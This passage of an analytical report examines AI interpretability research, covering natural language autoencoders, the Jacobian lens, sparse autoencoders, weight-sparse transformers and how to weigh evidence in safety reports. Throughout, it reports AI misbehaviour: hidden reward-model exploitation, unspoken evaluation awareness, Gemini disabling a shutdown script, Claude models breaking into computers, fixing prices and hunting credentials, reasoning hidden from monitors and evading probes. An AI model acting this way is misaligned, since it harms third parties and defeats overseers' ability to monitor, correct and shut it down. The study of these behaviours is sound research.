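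In another case, the team asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the question.

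NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised some safety tests without saying so, which bears on how Anthropic decides whether to release a model.

### The hidden-motive test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could help an investigator find a motive that researchers had planted in a model. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had earlier trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these flaws in its answers and to hide this.

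The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it didn't know about the earlier work. It could question the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a tool for searching the training data. To succeed, it had to show that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list odd habits such as adding chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

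Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator agent won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA on the response. The NLA described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

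This is a real improvement on a hard task, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The design also helped the NLA in ways that a real investigation might not:

- The team read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through named specific habits but never mentioned reward models. Somebody investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.
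- The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but both of its copies started from the target, which had already learned from them. A developer could do the same with its own model. An outsider without the weights could not.
- The team thought the grading rules from earlier work gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so it changed them. It then adjusted the rules until they matched two authors' judgements of 22 reports. The change is reasonable, but it favours methods like the team's own.

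When the agent had only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit. The NLA did help when the agent had the full training data, because the agent tended to search data from the later stages of training and miss the documents.

Outsiders can repeat this design on an open model, since Anthropic released its training code. They would need to plant a motive in the model and train an NLA for it.

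### The Jacobian lens and a replication on Qwen

The fourth study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), came out in July and mostly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later in the text.

For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a tiny change to an activation would change the final layer, and average this over a thousand prompts and many positions in each:

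$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

They multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step, which converts activations into word probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to mention a concept when the activation contains it.

The lens often lists words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language,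 continent and currency.

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that the lens finds. These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the team suppressed the most active ones, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, through which the brain would share a small amount of information among many separate processes. They acknowledge that the lens is an approximation and mostly limited to concepts that a single token can express.

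Anthropic sent Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind an advance draft, invited him and several neuroscientists and philosophers to comment, and published their responses alongside the study. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an early replication by Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They made a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

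| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Text with typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations between concepts | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
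| Factual questions in two steps | Unclear, since swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Rhymes in poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The result for two-step questions weakens the evidence that Qwen reasons through an intermediate fact. If the model first identifies France and then recalls Paris, swapping France should work better than swapping Paris in the layers between those two steps, as it did in Claude. Nanda thinks his questions may have been too easy, with answers too closely related to the intermediate facts. He suggests the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model.

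Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens can partly read it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims, some of which may not hold for other models. He has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

His team also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The lens showed these tokens on ambiguous sentences, puns and lines of poetry. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns and rhymes less often. The result is preliminary, but anyone can download the model.

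The lens takes little enough compute for others to try. Ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand. Nanda's team made a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, or about eight GPU-hours. Anthropic used 576 GPU-hours, a day and a half on sixteen GPUs, to make an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a guide to the lens, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

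### Methods that outsiders can check and findings they cannot

In all four studies, Anthropic withheld the Claude models' weights and the interpretability tools it had trained for them. Meanwhile, it released more and more software for use on other companies' models.

| Study | Claude models | Kept private, besides the weights | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoders | A feature browser |
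| Ameisen and colleagues and *On the Biology*, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer transcoders | Interactive graphs, code for viewing them, advice on training; later circuit-tracer for open models |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | NLAs for Claude | Training code, NLAs for open models and an online demo |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly Sonnet 4.5 | Lenses for Claude | Code and an online demo for open models |

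The papers also leave out details that would reveal Claude's size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their main NLAs are "two-thirds of the way through" each model instead of giving a layer number, and they use Gemma as their example of what training costs. But Nanda can state that the Qwen model he uses has 64 layers.

A failed replication on an open model is therefore hard to interpret. The lens didn't find the steps of an arithmetic problem in Qwen. This could mean that Qwen solves such problems differently, that the replication contained a mistake, or that the finding about Claude is less reliable than it looks. Running the same test on Claude would help separate these explanations, but outsiders can't do that. They can test more open models, though, and if the lens failed on arithmetic in ten capable ones, the result for Claude would start to look doubtful.

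Outsiders can sometimes check a model's behaviour through the API, but even this can fail. In one of the NLA experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while hidden instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always chose an even number. They report that this behaviour depends on small details of the setup and doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API. They deserve credit for publishing this, but outsiders apparently can't reproduce even the behaviour that the NLA was meant to explain.

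One of Anthropic's methods can support the findings of another, as the attribution graph did in the case of the rigged tool. This support is useful but not independent, because the same company chooses the cases, runs both methods and decides what to publish. The methods may also share errors. Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens with NLAs for detecting evaluation awareness. In his commentary, Nanda treats their agreement as modest support for both, because he expects the two methods to rely on some of the same structure in the model.

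In the July study, Anthropic also tried letting outsiders influence research on a closed model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists behind a leading version of the global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic before publication. They asked whether a concept enters Claude's workspace gradually or all at once, as their theory predicts for people. Anthropic added an experiment with ambiguous evidence and found that the later layers switched abruptly to one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache chose a question whose answer could have counted against the paper, but Anthropic still ran the experiment.

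Anthropic cites security as a reason for guarding its weights. It tightened its protections in May 2025 because a stolen model might help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. This is a serious reason to withhold Opus 4.6, but a weak one to withhold Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from early 2024 and is less capable than many models anyone can now download. Competition is probably a stronger reason to withhold Sonnet, since competitors could learn something about how Anthropic designs and trains its products even from an old model.

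Security is also a weaker objection to giving approved researchers the lens's word lists for Claude through the kind of white-box interface that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Many such lists might still help a competitor copy the model or someone get round its safeguards, so Anthropic would have to limit who could use the interface and how much.

Even so, Anthropic's detailed papers gave other researchers methods they could rebuild, and several groups did so within months. The papers also gave outsiders specific claims to test on other models, such as the claim that Claude plans ahead when it writes poetry. Publishing nothing about Claude would have protected Anthropic's secrets just as well, but it would have left the field with less to work on.

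Publication supports the method more than the particular claims about Claude, though, and those claims warrant more caution than Anthropic's announcements sometimes show. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic wrote that NLAs "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. In the paper, the explanations "suggest" such reasoning, which is a more fitting word because the method sometimes invents details.

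Nanda hopes to build a Jacobian lens for Gemini. If Google DeepMind publishes the results, readers could compare two closed models that rival companies have studied with the same method. Neither company could check the other's experiments, but DeepMind would have little commercial reason to claim it had reproduced a Claude result in Gemini if it hadn't.

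## Why DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from full reverse-engineering

Gemma Scope and the studies of Claude grew out of an ambitious programme to take a neural network apart until people understood everything it did. The teams behind them no longer make that their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026, when its researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially".

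Both teams have the weights of a frontier model and more compute than any university, so lack of access can't explain the change. Commercial incentives might, but dropping full reverse-engineering is only evidence of them if the work had some chance of succeeding, and researchers disagree about whether it did.

### What each team changed

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on the autoencoders. In its 2025 statement, the team replaces these goals with an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. A researcher starts from a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work) go well, then finds a "proxy task", a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress on the problem. In one such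 task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it.

The statement also recommends starting with the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, steering, linear probes, or reading what the model writes, and building something more elaborate only after these fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. The team also wants a better justification for studying tiny models such as GPT-2 small, because the findings may be quirks that don't carry over to frontier systems. That standard would be hard for many academic papers to meet.

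Anthropic previously aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how the components interact. Lindsey now prioritizes work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks | Full understanding of a model's mechanisms |
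| Main work now | Safety problems with a measurable proxy task, by whatever method works | Monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words; finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour |
| Less of | Basic research on sparse autoencoders; better reconstruction scores for their own sake | Long-term work on decomposing whole models |
| When it should pay off | Within about 10 years, with extra weight on the next 2 to 5 | Now, or within 6 to 18 months |
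| Basic science | Useful, but in bounded periods and with a test at the end | Continues, on how models think and how training generalises |

Both teams continued some of their earlier work as they changed direction. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as its statement. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May include a study of which features will steer a model, and the June update describes a new variant of the sparse autoencoder from Anthropic's fellowship programme. DeepMind's team says that its new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that whether it counts as such doesn't matter much.

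### What sparse autoencoders failed to do

Scientific disappointment is the best-documented explanation. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from DeepMind's team, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which reported results they hadn't considered a good fit for a paper. They had tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get round a model's safeguards, and the classifiers had to handle jailbreaks that were not in their training data.

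The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in an activation vector $x$. In its usual form, it estimates the probability of harmful intent as

$$p_{\text{dense}}(x) = s(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $s$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The alternative reads only a small set $S$ of autoencoder features:

$$p_{\text{sparse}}(x) = s\Big(\sum_{j \in S} v_j f_j(x) + c\Big)$$

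The team expected the sparse probe to do better on new jailbreaks. If most harmful prompts in the training data happened to claim that the user was writing a novel, a dense probe, which uses thousands of numbers, might learn to detect that claim instead of harm. A probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as one for requests to hurt somebody, would have less room to learn that coincidence.

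The prediction was wrong, though the argument for it was sensible. Dense probes performed "nearly perfectly", while the sparse autoencoders did worse. The team concluded that linear probes work very well and need little compute, and it lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. On average across their datasets, probes built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression in every setting they tried. Simple baselines were also about as good at exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled data, tasks where autoencoders had at first seemed useful. The paper was peer reviewed, but it isn't independent of DeepMind, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both studies. The Stanford team behind AxBench, which had no stake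 in DeepMind's strategy, had also found that simple baselines beat autoencoders.

These results count against one tool, sparse autoencoders, for one kind of job. In its December statement, Google DeepMind still recommends them for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. The team mostly regrets how it spent 2024, when it measured progress by how well autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given sparsity without knowing what a slightly better score meant. Nobody could say, for example, how much error was acceptable if the goal was to know whether a model was lying.

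The statement's case against full reverse-engineering goes beyond autoencoders. Frontier models now act over many turns, with tools and long stretches of written reasoning, so the algorithm researchers would have to explain is far larger than the one that chooses a single word. Also, when a researcher disables one component of a model, later components partly compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component did. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, summarized Nanda's view more starkly, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

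Full reverse-engineering may be more viable than it seemed. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts because of superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function. The reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *I Can See Everything* ranged from OpenAI staff calling the work a major moment in scientific history to interpretability researchers calling it fine. Mowshowitz considers it important but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. Goodfire has a commercial interest in optimism about interpretability.

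If Cammarata is right, DeepMind was partly disappointed by a tool built for a problem that is milder than everyone thought. That alone wouldn't make the tool's replacement useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic also argued, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. When they used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind found with autoencoder features. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

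Disappointment is a good explanation for DeepMind's change. The team made a prediction that failed, then cut back the work, and only later announced a new strategy. It also published results that made much of its own previous year look like a mistake. By contrast, the reasons Lindsey puts first in Anthropic's statement are about what safety work needs now, not failed methods.

### Written reasoning as a less reliable guide

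Current language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. This has been one of the most useful safety tools available, and it requires no interpretability. It depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect problems from what the model writes.

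DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where a simple method was enough. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. Gemini could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did, even when told to allow the shutdown. Applying white-box methods to a model of that size takes a lot of resources, so the team started by reading the chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused about which of two instructions took precedence. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, Gemini complied every time, so they stopped there.

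A year later, Lindsey argues that this simple method is becoming less effective. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens inside the model, researchers need tools that inspect activations directly.

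Two rival companies have reported the same trend in their own products, and neither gains an obvious sales advantage from admitting it, which makes the trend fairly credible. But the companies made these measurements themselves, and the results only compare a model with its predecessors. They don't show how often either model conceals anything. The ability to reason without writing out the steps isn't concealment, though it is a problem for anyone who checks only the written steps.

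The two "pragmatic" shifts rest on nearly opposite premises about models' written reasoning. DeepMind could recommend starting with simple methods partly because that reasoning was informative, while Anthropic wants better tools for looking inside models because the reasoning is becoming less informative.

Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 suggests that its worry about hidden reasoning is sincere. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also begun to assess how major algorithmic advances affect monitorability before using them in training. A six-week delay is significant when a few months separate the leading American companies. However, much of the extra work concerned the theft of model weights, so the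 delay doesn't show how much Anthropic worries about hidden reasoning.

Urgency alone doesn't favour short-term research. A probe on activations can flag a concept that somebody has labelled, but it may fail if developers also train against it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that a model penalised whenever a probe detects "cat" can end up storing the concept in a different direction that the probe doesn't detect. One reader of *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, a defence of the ambitious programme, argues that an AI might in the worst case encrypt its thoughts, leaving overseers with nothing to read. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to want deeper understanding soon. Lindsey's window of 6 to 18 months makes sense if that understanding couldn't arrive in time.

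### Company need

The third explanation is that the new work is more useful to a company that sells a model. Anthropic has had to explain cyber exploits by its systems against real people and organisations, and Lindsey describes a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis and "legible public communication" about what went wrong. Customers, regulators and journalists all want such explanations, and a complete map of a model's circuits finished in 2035 would come too late to provide them.

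Debugging serves the product just as directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how natural language autoencoders led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples after an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Any software company would want that fault fixed, whatever it thought about AI risk. Their paper also used the method to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, and it is hard to see how an outsider could divide the cost of the research between safety and quality control.

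Some details suggest that company needs don't fully explain the shift, at least at DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, which it defines as work on real-world uses today, such as monitoring for near-term misuse. It urges academics to adopt the same approach and credits several academics and independent researchers, who had no model to sell, with arguing for it earlier. It also identifies a bias in the opposite direction, in that the field probably does too much curiosity-driven science because researchers find it appealing.

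Anthropic's list is more mixed. Its first item is misalignment that a model doesn't verbalise, which customers may never notice. A company that cared only about its product would concentrate on faults that customers do notice, so this priority fits urgency better than commercial incentives. Another item, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, fits both explanations equally well.

The public evidence therefore shows when the two labs changed strategy, but not why. DeepMind's change followed failed predictions, and Anthropic's came in a year of incidents and less readable models. To tell how far urgency or company need drove these changes, someone would have to see how managers divided staff and compute, and which proposals they turned down when safety and product goals conflicted. A team can also sincerely believe in the safety case for a project while its employer funds it for a different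 reason.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI faces the same commercial pressures as the other two companies, but in November 2025 it published basic research aimed at full explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks to be less tangled from the start, instead of following the standard approach of trying to untangle a finished network. Leo Gao had earlier used the standard approach when he led OpenAI's work on the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4.

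In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step. They started with a full network and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across the network.

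The models learned from Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a program, for example by closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They multiplied each node's activation $x_i$ by a switch that is either 0 or 1:

$$x_i \mapsto x_i \odot \sigma(\tau_i)$$

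Here $\sigma$ is a step function, and training adjusts $\tau_i$ to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping task error low. A node that is off stays at its average activation rather than zero, so it carries no information about the particular input.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predict text equally well. They were also tested more strictly than most circuits in the literature. The model could still do the task when every node outside the circuit was frozen, and performance collapsed when only the circuit's own few nodes were frozen.

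The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head completes the mechanism by using the first signal to find the mark and copying the second signal to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the result with a threshold. The researchers could predict from the circuit alone that averaging would cause errors on long lists. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as a single bracket among 20, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the model did fail on them, as did dense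 models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had worked out.

This is the sort of success the ambitious programme promised, in which researchers understand a mechanism and correctly predict a failure they had not seen. But the team interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each by hand. Keeping a model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. Setting most weights to zero saves little computation during training, because the procedure still calculates an update for every weight. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs 10 billion weights in total. Gao and colleagues call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier abilities. DeepMind raises the same objection to inherently interpretable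 models in general, saying there is no sign that they will become cheap enough.

As a proposed way round this, the researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two at every layer with "bridges", small translators that convert each model's activations into the other's. If the researchers can swap activations between the models midway and still get the dense model's output, the sparse model can serve as a readable stand-in. The results so far are preliminary.

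OpenAI released the weights, the circuits and the code for viewing them, so outsiders can check these results, which they can't do for the GPT-4 dictionary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has already used one of the models. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. OpenAI gave up little by releasing this work, because a model that completes toy Python programs isn't a product and reveals nothing about OpenAI's products.

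The project shows that a company can fund basic research, but not that it will do so at the scale of a frontier model, where the money is concentrated.

### The defence of full explanation, and who is left to attempt it

Gao has also defended the ambitious programme in a personal capacity. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, he argues that the programme is not dead and that the field keeps finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully. He favours understanding over quick results because it helps diagnose why a model behaves as it does. For example, a model might behave well because it has good aims or because it has noticed that it is being tested. When both explanations predict the same outputs, researchers have to examine the mechanism to tell which is correct.

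One objection to Gao is that nobody could hold a full explanation of a frontier model in their head, because the weights contain so much of the world's detail. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by a Stanford academic, counters this kind of pessimism by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. The comparison is encouraging, but it supports full reverse-engineering less than it seems to, because biology has cured diseases with very partial knowledge of cells. DeepMind argues roughly the same about models, that partial understanding can be useful.

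Other critics object to the pragmatic approach's standard for judging research. A commenter on DeepMind's statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical benefits of their theories, let alone benefits that would arrive within ten years. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger named Yogesh argues that understanding a model and improving a score can't remain equal goals, because researchers will end up pursuing the score at the expense of understanding. His example is natural language autoencoders, which help an agent win an auditing game even though nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the sentence may be made up.

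DeepMind's team concedes much of this. It agrees that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, says its own members disagree about how much of it to do, and wants some of the field to continue doing it. It claims only that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a pragmatic one. That advice is sound for one researcher but risky if everyone follows it, particularly when two leading teams have moved the same way about a year apart.

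The available headcounts are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability, and 50 to 100 on monitors that are cheap to run and flag hidden misalignment (on its *Monitoring concepts* page). Lindsey and Nanda appear in both groups, so the figures can't be added together. Both estimates predate Anthropic's announcement.

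The other side consists of OpenAI's six-author project, parts of Goodfire, the basic science that Anthropic has kept, and academics. Dan Mossing, one of the six at OpenAI, has probably moved to Anthropic, since his name also appears on Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Another reader of Gao's essay, *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, proposed in the comments a new laboratory that would fully explain a model with one layer, then one with two, then one with four.

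Universities could do that work, because the models are small, OpenAI's weights are public, and a circuit takes about a day of one person's time. Academics who are often criticised for studying small models may be the main group still trying to explain any model completely. But applying the result to a frontier system such as Claude or Gemini would require a bridge from the sparse model, which would need the closed model's activations throughout training. The interpretability teams with access to those activations have chosen to work mainly on other problems.

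## Whether interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports informs or reassures

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests and risks. It also publishes periodic risk reports, and in 2026 it added investigations of several incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' computers. Some of these documents include evidence from the model's activations, gathered with the kinds of tools Anthropic describes in its papers.

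Readers have to trust Anthropic at every stage of that work. Its researchers choose the method, run it on a model that nobody else can inspect, and interpret the result, and the company benefits from a favourable reading. This can mislead readers even if nobody lies, because researchers facing a launch date might stop looking once the results seem fine, or overstate a weak result. The research serves as reassurance if it leaves readers less worried than the evidence warrants.

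### Safetywashing and how to recognise it

Critics of AI companies call this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for presenting general improvements in ability as progress on safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a company can report better safety scores without doing any safety work.

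In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that researchers were far from being able to audit a model for deception by looking inside it, and that attractive results could give people a false sense of control.

Before Anthropic published its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which described the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Stephen Casper wrote down predictions of what it would contain. His review, *EIS XIII*, praised the experiments but said they fell short of his expectations, because they were mostly striking examples and didn't show that sparse autoencoders were competitive at a practical task. He had begun to suspect that safetywashing explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety work did.

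Sparse autoencoders later did worse than simple baselines in AxBench and in Google DeepMind's own tests, which supports Casper's technical complaint. His suspicion about motives is harder to assess. DeepMind's team also committed to sparse autoencoders and later regretted it, and Anthropic's researchers may have made the same honest mistake.

Outsiders can't see motives, but they can ask three questions about any piece of evidence in a safety report:

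- Would Anthropic have published a bad result? A company that has published bad results before is more believable when it publishes a good one.
- Did the result change a decision? If Anthropic would have released the model whatever the researchers found, the research didn't protect anybody.
- Can an outsider check it? Otherwise the reader has only the company's interpretation.

### Internal evidence in the system cards

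Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour there was weaker evidence of safety than usual. Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during the later stages of training and found some that responded to fake or contrived situations. They suppressed these features and ran the tests again.

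In some conditions the model then misbehaved more, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. No outsider could have learned this by talking to the model. Anthropic reported the result in the system card and released the model, which it considered better aligned than its predecessors.

That is a good answer to the question about publication. The answer about decisions is unclear, because a reader can't tell how much extra misbehaviour would have delayed the release. The answer about checking is bad, because outsiders have neither Sonnet 4.5's weights nor the dictionary in which the researchers found the features.

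The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found a subtler version of the same problem. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into readable descriptions, suggested that the model recognised some safety tests without saying so. Counting only the model's written remarks would have underestimated how often it recognised a test. The finding is awkward for Anthropic because it weakens the evidence from behavioural tests, which support much of the case for releasing a model.

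NLAs affected Anthropic's work in the case of the Russian answers, but it's less clear what the company did differently because of the finding about evaluation awareness. As with Sonnet 4.5, outsiders can't check that finding on the model itself.

Later system cards contain plenty of bad news, though much of it comes from observing the models' behavior. Anthropic mentions several examples in its September 2026 assessment of the break-ins. Claude Fable 5 persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Anthropic's tests for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card found that its newer models still sometimes reason their way around a rule, though less often than older ones.

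At least one finding in these cards affected a decision. When Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities, Jack Lindsey cited Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at reasoning without writing out the steps. But the cards didn't prepare readers for the break-ins in the summer of 2026. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in them.

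### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models had a hidden goal, and that a method caught 12% of them and never raised a false alarm. Nobody knows how many models have hidden goals, and the 12% is the low end of how often Anthropic's investigator agent, equipped with an NLA, found one motive that researchers had planted in a single model.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 would have a hidden goal. The method would catch 12 of them and pass the other 88, along with all 900 models that have nothing to hide. A model that passes is therefore one of 988, of which 88 have a hidden goal:

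$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.10 \times (1 - 0.12)}{0.10 \times (1 - 0.12) + 0.90} = \frac{0.088}{0.988} \approx 8.9\%$$

The clean result lowers the probability from 10% to 8.9%, which shouldn't persuade anybody to release a model they were worried about. If the method caught 90% of hidden goals, 10 of the 910 models that passed would have one, or about 1.1%, which might reasonably change somebody's mind. To halve the original probability, a method would have to catch about 53% of them.

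Adding weak methods helps, but slowly. Five methods that each caught 12%, with unrelated misses, would lower the probability to about 5.5%. Real methods would probably do worse because they tend to share blind spots, as NLAs and the Jacobian lens may.

The developer learns much more from an alarm than from its absence. If the method never raises a false alarm, each of the 12 models it flags has a hidden goal. Even if it also flagged 2% of the models without one, 12 of the 30 flagged models would have a hidden goal. That is 40%, four times the starting figure, and easily enough to justify a closer look. So a weak method can be well worth running even though the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

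A point in favour of the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 results is that both gave readers a reason to trust the other tests less. False reassurance is the biggest problem when a company reports that it searched a model's activations and found nothing, but doesn't say how often the search would have found something that was there.

### The break-ins of 2026

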